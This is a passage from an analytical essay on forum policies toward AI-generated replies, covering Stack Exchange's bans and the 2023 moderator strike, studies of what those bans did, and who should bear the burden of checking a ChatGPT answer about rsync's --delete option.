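A researcher could measure the whole drop by showing the same reply to two randomly chosen groups, with an AI label for only one of them. Any difference in their ratings would be due to the label. To find out how much of the drop was justified, the researcher would also need to know how often labelled and unlabelled replies are right. The answer would also depend on what the groups were rating, because a label is a fair reason to doubt an untested claim about an empty folder but not to find the same sentence less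 clear.

Isley and colleagues studied the penalty without randomly assigning labels. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 real essays and guessed whether an AI had written them. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the applicant's background, an automated measure of essay quality, and whether a detector classed the essay as AI-written. The lower marks could reflect a penalty for AI use, but an officer who found an essay hollow might have marked it down and guessed AI for the same reason. Adjusting for the automated measure can't rule this out, because it agreed only fairly well with the officers' ratings (a correlation of 0.7).

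The researchers also looked at real admissions decisions in 2023 and 2024. Each AI-written essay was associated with a 2.6-point lower chance of admission, compared with applicants whose records and essays were similar. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, for a total gap of about 6 points. Differences the researchers couldn't observe might explain some of this gap.

The penalty might have been fair even if suspicion caused all of it, because the programme prohibited AI and used the essays partly to judge how well applicants write. A forum reader who only wants to know about rsync isn't judging the poster's writing.

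### Do honest users come off worst?

Disclosure rules disadvantage people who tell the truth about using AI. At curl, people soon stopped admitting to AI use on the project's form. Suppose disclosing AI use loses a post 100 readers, and a member caught hiding it loses the same 100 and also receives a penalty. To make honesty the better choice, the penalty has to be as bad as losing about 5 more readers if moderators catch 95% of those who hide AI use, but 2,400 more if they catch only 4%.

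Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged at most 4% of them. Pangram was therefore about 20 times as likely to flag someone who openly had an AI polish a recent abstract as someone who disguised a fully generated one. The gap depends on the tool. When Jabarian and Imas used a different humanizer, StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories.

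Honest people can also break a rule without knowing it. On Hacker News, dang looked into comments that seemed AI-edited and found that most of the members who posted them had used something like a grammar checker, which they didn't think of as AI editing. Such a member will deny using AI and then look like a liar when a detector flags the comment.

Enforcement that varies from person to person, as under LessWrong's earlier policy, adds to the unfairness. Automatic labels apply the same test to everyone, and people gain nothing by making a false declaration. But the labels still favour people who know how to disguise a text over those who never thought they needed to.

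Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions punish nobody on a detector's score alone, and that they also look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. This advice suits dissertations better than forum posts, because hardly anyone keeps drafts of a three-line reply. A wrongly accused member may have no evidence except their ability to answer questions about what they wrote.

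## What happened when question-and-answer sites banned them

Wrong accusations helped cause a 2023 strike on Stack Exchange, a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow. Members of each site make most of its rules and elect volunteer moderators to enforce them, but a company owns the network.

By April 2023, 18 of the sites had banned machine-written answers, and their moderators were deleting them and suspending some of the people who posted them. On 29 May, Stack Exchange (2023) privately told moderators to stop relying on AI-text detectors and suspending people for AI-generated content. The company had concluded that no detector worked as advertised on its data, and that the suspensions showed an "alarming native language bias". In a public policy announced the next day, it added that suspensions might be turning away many legitimate contributors.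 Moderators could still delete a bad post, but not merely because it seemed machine-written.

Philippe Beaudette, Stack Overflow's vice president of community, said that the use of detectors had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The rise doesn't show how many suspensions were mistaken. Some of those people may well have been innocent, but newcomers hoping to earn a quick reputation also had the most to gain from pasting in ChatGPT's answers. Moderators replied that detectors had never been their main evidence. If so, the detectors' error rates don't show how often the moderators were wrong.

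On 5 June, moderators and other volunteers went on strike. They stopped handling members' reports, closing and deleting posts, and running the network's anti-spam bot. In an open letter, they argued that the policy would let false information and plagiarism spread, and that the company had overruled communities without consulting them. Beaudette called the strikers a small number, 22% of moderators. A striker known as Mithical told IT Brew that the strikers made up most, if not all, of the network's most active moderation teams.

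The strikers also had older complaints. For *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many still resented that the company had removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning in 2019. They were also angry that it had stopped publishing its regular archive of the sites' content, which they regarded as shared knowledge. One former moderator thought that the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015. The researchers contacted 195 people to get 14 interviews, so they may have heard mostly from those who cared the most. Still, control over the sites' rules seems to have mattered as much in the strike as the AI policy itself.

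Three representatives from each side reached an agreement on 2 August after several weeks of talks. Communities could keep their bans, but moderators needed better evidence to enforce them. They could again remove a post for being machine-written if they had one strong indicator of AI use or several weaker ones. The two sides approved a restrictive initial list of indicators, which they expected to extend. The company also published its private instruction, and Beaudette apologised for how some of the language had come across.

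### The rules today

Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), as it stood on 29 July, bans all use of generative AI in posts, including to reword a human-written answer. The only exception is the text on members' profiles. According to the page, the original ban was temporary because the few moderators present that weekend felt they had no right to impose a permanent rule on everyone else. Members' votes later showed overwhelming support for the ban. The page still gives the 2022 reason for it, a low rate of correct answers.

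Other sites in the network set their own rules. According to *UQ* (2025), a project that tests models on unsolved questions, the sites for mathematics and science fiction forbid AI-generated content, while those for physics, history and cryptography allow it with a proper reference. Server Fault, a site for system administrators, also allows it with a reference. Under its policy, *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, moderators will probably delete an unreferenced AI answer, and the poster will lose any reputation earned from it. In the backup case, pasting the reply without comment would therefore break the rules of both Stack Overflow and Server Fault, while naming ChatGPT as the source would satisfy only Server Fault.

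### Stack Overflow compared with Reddit

To find out what Stack Overflow's ban did, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. *Unraveling the Impact*, published in *Information Systems Research*, uses Reddit's AskProgramming forum for comparison. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. If answers grew by 20 words on a site with a ban and by 5 words on a site without one, the method attributes the other 15 words to the ban, assuming that both sites would otherwise have changed equally.

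After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than AskProgramming's, and they received more upvotes. The researchers found no clear change in the wording of questions. But people posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

The size of these effects depends on the sample. The online appendix to *Unraveling the Impact* reports a gain of about 0.8 votes per answer in one check on 877,220 answers, and about 0.4 in another on 541,897. In the first check, the coefficients for length (0.37), complexity (0.24) and positivity (0.03) are also statistically significant. One estimate of the fall in activity is about 0.08 answers per user per week, with a larger fall among users with high reputations. Another, from a much smaller sample, is 1.2 answers per week.

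The ban's effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's, because Stack Overflow introduced the ban only five days after ChatGPT came out. If ChatGPT drew more people away from Stack Overflow than from AskProgramming, which had no ban, comparing the two sites would wrongly attribute the difference to the ban. This probably happened. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that Stack Overflow's activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Reddit's programming communities showed no detectable fall in participation. The apparent drop in posting is therefore weak evidence against the ban.

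The researchers tried to address this problem in two ways. They repeated the analysis around Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which came months after the chatbot's release, and report that the results support their findings. They also asked 440 people to imagine answering a question on a forum that had prohibited AI. On a scale from −2 (extremely decrease) to 2 (extremely increase), participants said on average that they would put in more effort (0.62), be friendlier (0.38) and show slightly more depth of knowledge (0.11). This is some evidence that a ban can change how people write, but people often overestimate how hard they would work, and the participants didn't have to write an answer.

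### Bans across the network

When a study covers a ban on only one site, something else about that site could have caused the change. In a July 2026 working paper, *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues instead studied bans that Stack Exchange sites adopted at different times. They matched 15 of the 18 sites with bans to 85 sites without one, using factors including each site's age, its subject area, how many questions it received and how often people answered them. They then followed all 100 sites from ChatGPT's release until 8 April 2023.

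Sites with a ban received about 13% more questions than expected from the comparison. The number of answers per question didn't change noticeably. But the share of questions with an accepted answer (one the asker marked as having solved the problem) within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%. The researchers use this share to measure efficiency.

The effects differed between kinds of site. Ma and colleagues compared science and technology (STEM) sites with the rest, and also split the sites in half by two other measures separately. The first was how reliable ChatGPT was on a site's questions, which they estimated by putting 1,612 old questions to it and having two people rate its answers from 1 to 5 against the accepted human ones. The second was how much social interaction members expected, which they estimated from published ratings of how socially relevant each word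 in a question was.

| Sites | Change in questions | Change in share with an accepted answer within eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | +13% | −3.3 points |
| STEM | No clear change | No clear change |
| Non-STEM | +22% | −6.7 points |
| ChatGPT more reliable | No clear change | −5.1 points |
| ChatGPT less reliable | +22% | No clear change |
| More social | +11% | No clear change |
| Less social | No clear change | −6.9 points |

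Ma and colleagues' explanation is that people value a site more when it promises something a chatbot can't provide. A ban made the site more attractive to askers where ChatGPT answered badly, and it did little harm there because useful answers already depended on human work. Where ChatGPT answered well, a ban took away a quick way to produce acceptable answers.

The evidence about reliability is fairly good, because the difference between the two halves was statistically significant for both outcomes. The evidence about social interaction is weaker. The estimated rise in questions was slightly larger on the less social sites (14%), but too uncertain to be a clear change. The difference between the more and less social sites was not significant for questions and was only borderline for speed. The researchers also divided the sites by one measure at a time, so they didn't show that a ban slows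 answers most where ChatGPT is reliable and there is little social interaction.

Part of the fall in efficiency may be due to the extra questions. Suppose a site gets 100 questions a week, and 17 of them have an accepted answer within eight hours. If the site then gets 113 questions and still only 17 have an accepted answer in that time, the share falls to 15%. This would account for about 2 of the 3.3 points without anyone answering more slowly. The extra questions can't explain the result on sites where ChatGPT was reliable, because the share there fell by 5.1 points without a clear rise in questions.

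Human involvement also seemed to increase. On non-STEM sites with a ban, questions and answers became longer, more subjective and more concerned with social matters. Across the sites, more experienced members did more of the asking and answering. Longer and more personal questions take longer to answer, so some of the delay may have come from people asking for help a chatbot couldn't give.

The average effect across all the sites is less certain than the headline suggests. Some sites introduced bans earlier than others, which can bias an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. When Ma and colleagues used a method designed for this situation, they found no statistically significant effect across all the sites. On non-STEM sites, they still found 17% more questions and an 11-point fall in prompt accepted answers.

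Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about questions. They also studied bans on Stack Exchange, but used other sites to predict what would have happened without a ban. They found that questions and answers became fewer and worse, and that members resolved fewer questions. They attribute the decline to people replacing some of the banned answers with human ones that were even worse on average, which discouraged others from asking. These findings conflict with the rise in upvotes reported in *Unraveling the Impact*.

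The choice of sites may explain some of the disagreement. According to Ma and colleagues, Stack Overflow dominates the communities that Wang and Zheng studied, so their estimate may include people who left for ChatGPT. Stack Overflow can't have been among Ma and colleagues' matched sites, because the busiest of those received only about 525 questions in a week. Questions could have risen on small sites about language or the arts while falling on a huge programming site.

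### Did the bans reduce machine-written answers?

A ban can have the effects that Ma and colleagues describe only if people notice it or moderators enforce it. The researchers ran a detector on about 230,000 answers and classed 3.6% as machine-written. Before the bans, the rate was similar on sites that later introduced one and sites that did not. Afterwards it fell sharply on the sites with bans and rose slightly on the others. Detectors of that period made many mistakes, but mistakes alone could explain this pattern only if they had changed on one group of sites and not the other. The bans probably reduced machine-written answers without eliminating them.

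In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) looked for AI use by counting 56 words that LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, excluding Stack Overflow. From the spring of 2023, these words appeared in about 14% more answers than earlier trends predicted. Liu also tracked 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about as common as these 56, and none rose by more than about 7%.

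The rise varied between sites. Among the third of sites where members had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, the words became about 29% more common relative to the ordinary ones, while among the most edited third they did not become more common. The pattern also appeared in answers that nobody had edited, so editors removing AI-sounding words can't be the whole explanation. The words spread least where people often revised their own answers, perhaps because members who revise their work are less inclined to paste in a chatbot's answer.

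Liu had no record of which sites had bans or when they began, so the results can't separate the effect of a ban from that of careful members. The words didn't spread on some sites, including the one for role-playing games, whose members voted to ban AI answers in February 2023. But even before ChatGPT, members there edited more than half of all answers within a month of posting. The results do suggest that AI-style writing kept spreading across the network while many of its sites prohibited it.

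### A faster answer may still be wrong

None of these measures shows whether a ban made answers more accurate. An upvote shows that a reader liked an answer, and acceptance shows that it satisfied the asker. In the backup case, the asker might accept the pasted reply within minutes because the explanation of `--delete` solved the immediate problem. Ma and colleagues' measure would count this as an efficient answer, and the false claim about the empty folder would cause no trouble until the drive was unplugged.

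A ban could therefore appear harmful when it was doing some good. Suppose that 17 of 100 questions get a prompt accepted answer, and that 4 of these answers are machine-written, including 2 with serious errors. If a ban removes all 4 and nobody replaces them in time, the measured efficiency falls by 4 percentage points, but the site has lost only 2 good answers. Whether the ban helps overall depends on how much harm the errors would have done. To find out, researchers would have to check a random sample of answers from before and after each ban, including answers that moderators had deleted.

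### A programming site, a support group and a debating forum

For a programming site, the comparison of STEM sites suggests that a ban in early 2023 did not greatly change how many questions people asked or how fast they got answers. But the estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with anything from a 9% fall in questions to a rise of more than 20%, and with a fall of nearly 4 points in prompt accepted answers.

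The studies also date from a time when ChatGPT was much worse at programming. If a ban slows answers mainly where models are reliable, it would probably slow them more on a programming site now. But askers can get a chatbot's answer directly, and those who still come to the site may have tried that already. The studies can't show which of these changes matters more. They also don't compare a ban with a rule like Server Fault's, which would keep the answer and let the asker see where it came from.

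None of the studies covers a support group, such as a forum for people caring for a sick relative. The nearest evidence is from the more social Stack Exchange sites, where people asked more questions after a ban and got accepted answers about as quickly as before. A ban might also encourage members of a support group to speak up. But they may want sympathy, or the company of someone who has been through the same thing, and there may be no single answer for them to accept. Nobody measured whether people felt less alone or received harmful advice.

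A thread on a debating forum can be valuable even if it ends without agreement. Such a forum has no equivalent of accepted answers to count, and upvotes may show only which side has more supporters. The 440-person experiment suggests that members might try harder if the forum prohibited AI, but it was about answering questions, not arguing. None of these studies estimates whether a ban would improve the arguments on a debating forum or change anybody's mind.

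## Who should do the checking

Even a strict ban lets some machine-written replies through, and many forums don't have one, so somebody still has to check whether the replies are right. In the backup case, four parties could have caught the false claim about the empty folder: the poster, the asker and other readers, the forum's moderators, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### The duty to support a claim

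The poster is the obvious candidate, on the principle that whoever makes a claim must support it. The poster chose to make the claims and knows where they came from. If the duty fell on everyone else, one person could keep posting claims and leave the rest of the forum to refute them.

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, the editor who "adds or restores" material must show that it is verifiable by giving an inline citation to a reliable published source that directly supports it. Other editors may remove material that lacks such a citation without having to show that it is false.

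Whoever posts a claim is responsible for supporting it, no matter who wrote it. An editor who restores someone else's paragraph takes on the same burden as its author, so by this standard a poster who pastes in ten claims from ChatGPT must support all ten. The developers of CPython, the standard version of Python, give contributors a similar rule in *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*: "You are responsible for what you submit", whether or not an AI drafted it.

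The burden can also shift to the person who objects. Once a Wikipedia editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who removes the material must name a specific problem, such as the source not supporting the claim. If the poster had linked to a passage in the rsync manual, the sceptic would have to show, for example, that it is about read errors and not empty folders. Forums can accept more kinds of support than Wikipedia, which requires a published source even if the editor is sure of the fact. Wikipedia would not accept the output of a test with two scratch folders, but on a computing forum it is better evidence than most web pages.

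Until the poster offers some support for the reply, nobody else has a duty to refute it, and they may ignore it. In the thread *AI posts on this website*, a member of the forum for the Swift programming language opposed an outright ban on LLM posts, but thought people should be able to refuse to engage with them and with anyone who often posts them.

Readers are free to ignore a reply, but that doesn't give them the right to call it false or accuse its poster. The Swift thread started because one member took offence at another's answer and suspected that AI had written it. The other member had written every word, but took the answer down out of respect for the complaint. A moderator called such public accusations unacceptable and asked members with suspicions to report the post privately and then ignore the account.

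Ignoring a reply can also mislead the asker, who may take silence for agreement. A member who doesn't want to check the backup reply can write "has anyone tested this?" That takes as little time as writing "that's ChatGPT" and gives the asker a better idea of what to do next.

### What "ChatGPT says" changes

Suppose the poster had written, "ChatGPT says rsync deletes nothing when the source folder is empty." Taken literally, this is a claim about ChatGPT's output, and the pasted text fully supports it. If the poster were claiming nothing more, anyone could avoid responsibility for checking a reply by adding "ChatGPT says" to it.

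But the asker wanted to know about rsync. People who answer a question normally imply that they think the answer will help, even when they attribute it to ChatGPT. If the poster doesn't know whether the answer is any good, the asker needs to know that too.

Disclosure therefore relieves the poster of vouching for the claims about rsync, but passes the work of checking them to readers. This is fair if readers want the text, as they would if the asker had written "I can't get into ChatGPT, could somebody paste its answer?", but usually nobody has asked for it. In *Posting results from generative "AI" (LLM) queries*, Stanley asked members of a mailing list for the OpenStack software to name the source of anything they hadn't worked out themselves, and added that the people asking questions had probably tried ChatGPT already.

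Leaving the checking to readers does less harm if they can easily skip machine-written text. *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, from web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, requires contributors to label LLM text in discussions and set it apart, for instance in a collapsible section. In *What is this forums position on generated text when posted into threads?*, the member who complained of a "reversal of responsibility" reported that the Nomad Gate forum has a special wrapper for such text and a way to report text posted without it. That member also wanted posters to revise or delete replies that were largely unverified, which a wrapper doesn't require.

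A poster who uses ChatGPT without saying so presents the claims as their own, and so owes more support for them than one who discloses it. The honest poster should not get the worse reception. A draft rule in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* tries to avoid this by advising members who suspect an answer is machine-written to simply ask where it came from, and then remind the poster to name the source in future.

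Most labels describe how a text was written but leave out what anyone did to check it. One Swift member proposed four grades of disclosure, from no AI at all, through translation and rewording, to text produced from a prompt alone. A generated reply that the poster tested for an hour would get the same label as one the poster never read. If the poster instead wrote, "ChatGPT wrote this, and I've tested everything except the part about the empty folder," readers would have only that part left to check.

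### Ten minutes or two hours

The main practical argument for making posters check replies is that it saves readers time. If a poster spends 10 minutes checking a reply that 50 readers would otherwise each have spent 10 minutes checking, the poster saves them 500 minutes.

How much time a poster's check saves depends on what readers would otherwise have done. Suppose a reply has 50 readers and each check takes 10 minutes. If only five readers would have checked, the poster's check saves them 50 minutes and protects the other 45 from errors it catches. If all 50 distrust the poster and repeat the check, it saves nothing and the total rises to 510 minutes. Posters therefore need to show their checks in a form that readers can confirm quickly.

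The result can reverse when the poster knows much less than the readers. Suppose the poster has never used rsync and would need two hours to check the reply, while an expert would need two minutes. If one expert checks it and posts the finding, the check takes two minutes instead of 120. Even if 50 experts each checked it separately, they would take 100 minutes in total.

By this calculation, posters who know little should leave the checking to experts. But the expert then does the work while the poster gets the thanks. If 60 posters each leave the same expert a check that takes the expert two minutes but would take the poster two hours, the posters save 120 hours in total and the expert loses two. The compiler project LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" when reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth.

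An expert might also have typed a one-line warning faster than they could check the ten claims. A machine-written draft helps an expert only if checking it is quicker than writing an answer, which is more likely for a long script than for a short explanation.

The two hours wouldn't be entirely wasted either, because the poster would learn rsync. LLVM's developers forbid contributors to use AI tools on issues marked as good first tasks, since those tasks exist to help newcomers learn. In the Swift thread, a member likewise argued that people improve their understanding by finding questions they can answer, even if others have to correct them.

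With newer AI systems, two hours is a less realistic figure for many technical questions. A poster who knows nothing about rsync can ask one for a harmless test and run it within minutes. This doesn't help with questions like which backup service will still exist in ten years.

### Posting what you can't check

The Swift forum shows fairly clearly what a duty on posters involves. In the thread *Narrowed Any*, about a proposed language feature, a moderator wrote that the project's leaders were still working on an official LLM policy. The moderator expected it to allow LLM help for people who take personal responsibility for the result.

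The moderator gave two reasons for caution. Most people would feel they were lying if they made up a convincing claim to win an argument, but find it much easier to leave in one that an LLM wrote. An LLM can also produce so much text that other members give up on the conversation. The moderator said posters should therefore review everything for accuracy, "paying special attention to claims that you might not fully understand", and cut repetition.

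The moderator thought that an LLM will probably never save posters time if they do all this. It may instead help them learn something new and write a post they couldn't have written before. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about rsync can meet this standard, but only by learning enough to check the reply before posting it.

Others would rather such people started with something easier. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool for building websites, advises newcomers to begin with small contributions they can fully understand. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models recommends LLM help only to editors who can use it competently. Stanley's complaint shows why competence matters. Members of the OpenStack list had pasted in answers about a different open-source project with the same name as the one in question. They couldn't have checked those answers properly, because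 they hadn't understood the questions.

A person who can't check a reply shouldn't post it as an answer, but may still have a suggestion worth passing on. For example, "ChatGPT mentioned an option called `--backup-dir`, which might be worth looking up" gives the asker a useful lead and does little harm if the option turns out to be irrelevant. The unchecked claim that an empty folder is safe is far more dangerous. Posting an unchecked suggestion is reasonable when readers can test it with little effort, a mistake would do little harm, and the asker couldn't have got it just as easily from a chatbot.

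### What only the reader knows

Even a careful poster can't check everything that matters to the asker. The poster doesn't know whether the backup is the asker's only other copy, or what the asker's computer does when someone unplugs the drive. Some systems leave an empty folder where the drive was, while others remove the folder, and rsync stops with an error. The asker also decides whether to run the script, so they are the last person who can prevent the damage.

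Someone who asks a question on a forum doesn't know the answer, and may not recognise which of a reply's claims is dangerous. If checking is left to readers, each of them has to repeat the same work, including those who know least. The rule that a claim is worth checking when the expected loss from an error exceeds the effort of checking helps only readers who can estimate both.

Readers can reduce the repetition by posting their findings in the thread. In the Swift discussion, a member described checking that starts only after something has gone wrong. People ask for help after trying an AI's suggestion, and those replying have to untangle it before they can get to the original problem. The member still wanted people to mention the AI, because it explains why they tried something that was never going to work.

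### Moderators and the site

A reader sees one odd reply, but a moderator can look through the account's history and find forty like it. Moderators can also protect people who would never have suspected a problem. But they seldom know every subject on their forum, and checking each claim would take far more time than volunteers have.

Wikipedia has responded by giving volunteers less to check. Its citation rule already required editors to support what they added, but the rule works well only if a citation is a good sign that the source supports the text. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, which runs programmes for new Wikipedia editors, flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles (about 6%) as AI-written. It has also warned that generated text often fails verification against its own sources. Editors can see at a glance whether a sentence has a citation, but they have to open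 the source to check that it supports the sentence.

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors strengthened a guideline that already prohibited using LLMs to generate new articles from scratch. Under the guideline on writing articles with large language models, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions. More than 40 editors discussed the change, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support. Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2.

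Editors may use an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the LLM adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate rules. The first exception originally covered "refinements", but the wording narrowed to "basic copyedits" within days, as Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows. The guideline also warns that some people naturally write like an LLM, and requires evidence beyond style before anyone imposes sanctions.

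Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content leaves the checking to whoever wants to keep the text. It applies to certain editors with a history of AI use. If the timing and pattern of their edits match others that are very likely AI-generated, anyone may undo those edits without reviewing them. Anyone may also restore them, but must first review the text and its sources closely, fix any problems, and take responsibility for the result. Good material will disappear if nobody cares enough to check it, but volunteers no longer have to investigate hundreds of edits to remove the bad ones.

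Quick removal is harsh on people who are wrongly suspected. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience describes being falsely accused over an article they had mostly written themselves, and calls trying to get a remedy "bruising". If a rule lets volunteers remove text without checking it, writers need a workable way to appeal.

Stack Exchange tried hiding machine-written answers until someone had checked them. In February 2025 it announced a trial on its sites for arts and crafts, the Raspberry Pi computer and user experience, according to Techzine's *Stack Exchange to experiment with AI answers after all*. As Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* (2025) explains, an LLM wrote a private answer to any question that met the site's criteria. Moderators and members with enough reputation could see it, with a warning that it might be wrong.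 If enough of them verified it and its score was positive, it became public under the name "Answer Bot".

Having members check machine-written answers protects askers from answers that nobody has looked at. It can also save time overall. If three members each spend 10 minutes checking an answer, they save time if more than three readers would otherwise have made the same check. But the members are volunteers, and they are checking text that no person chose to post. The early response was largely negative.

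The score may also give less protection than it seems to. Suppose three members vote on each answer, and each independently fails to recognise 39% of the wrong ones, the rate among programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment. If all three had to approve an answer, about 6% of the wrong answers would get through (0.39³). But an answer needs only two votes out of three for a positive score, and about 34% of the wrong answers would get them, which is hardly better than relying on one member. A site that used this system would do better to ask members what they had tested than to count their votes.

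### The company that makes the tool

OpenAI can prevent an error before anyone pastes it into a forum. If the company fixes the cause of its model's mistakes about empty folders, everyone who asks about them benefits, whereas a poster's check helps only one thread. The company also earns money from the answers and can measure how often they are wrong. A system that can run commands could even try the two-folder test in seconds before answering.

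AI companies have reduced fabrication but haven't eliminated it. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, said in June 2026 that newer models made things up less often but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He was explaining why Wikipedia wouldn't let AI play a direct role in editing its articles, which need to be more accurate than most forum advice.

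The main limitation of the company that makes the tool is that it isn't in the thread. It can lower the error rate across millions of answers, but it can't tell the asker whether a particular reply is wrong, and it doesn't know what the asker stands to lose. Posters can also undo its precautions by copying an answer without the links or warnings that came with it. The company should answer for releasing a tool that is needlessly unreliable or overconfident, but that doesn't excuse a poster who presents the tool's output to someone else as advice.

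### A reply that is cheap to check

Much of this conflict disappears if checking takes a minute instead of ten. A poster can help by quoting the exact passage that supports a claim, or linking to it. If the link goes to the front page of the rsync manual, readers still have to search a very long document. For a claim about what a program does, the most useful support is usually a small test that readers can run.

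Readers also need to know what the poster didn't check. Palisadoes' *AI Use Policy* asks contributors to a group of open-source projects to point out unknowns and assumptions. A heading alone is not enough. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, gives an example of a "Verification:" line that didn't show whether anyone had verified the work. "I tested this" is not much better, because readers can't tell what the test was.

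The poster in the backup case could have replied like this:

> Your script deletes files because of `--delete`, which removes anything from the backup that is no longer in the source folder. The rsync manual's summary is "delete extraneous files from dest dirs". Without that option, the old files stay in the backup.
>
> If the source folder is empty, rsync will empty the backup too. You can test this with a junk file:
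>
> ```
> mkdir -p /tmp/rsync-test/source /tmp/rsync-test/backup
> touch /tmp/rsync-test/backup/junk.txt
> rsync -a --delete /tmp/rsync-test/source/ /tmp/rsync-test/backup/
> ls /tmp/rsync-test/backup
> ```
>
> I ran this on Linux with rsync 3.4.1. The last command printed nothing, so `junk.txt` was gone.
>
> I haven't tested what your computer does when the drive is unplugged. It may leave an empty folder, and then the script would wipe your backup. I'd take `--delete` out until you've checked.
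>
> ChatGPT wrote the first draft. It was wrong about the empty folder, and I cut its claims about other options because I hadn't checked them.

This reply keeps three of the nine true claims, corrects the false one and drops the other six, which the asker didn't need. If the poster spent 10 minutes on it and each of 50 readers spends a minute running the commands, the total is 60 minutes instead of 500.

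An LLM could write the same reply, including the sentence about running the test, without anyone having run it. The commands would still work, and a reader who ran them would still learn how `--delete` behaves. A poster who runs them before posting will also find that the tenth claim is false, even if they knew nothing about rsync.
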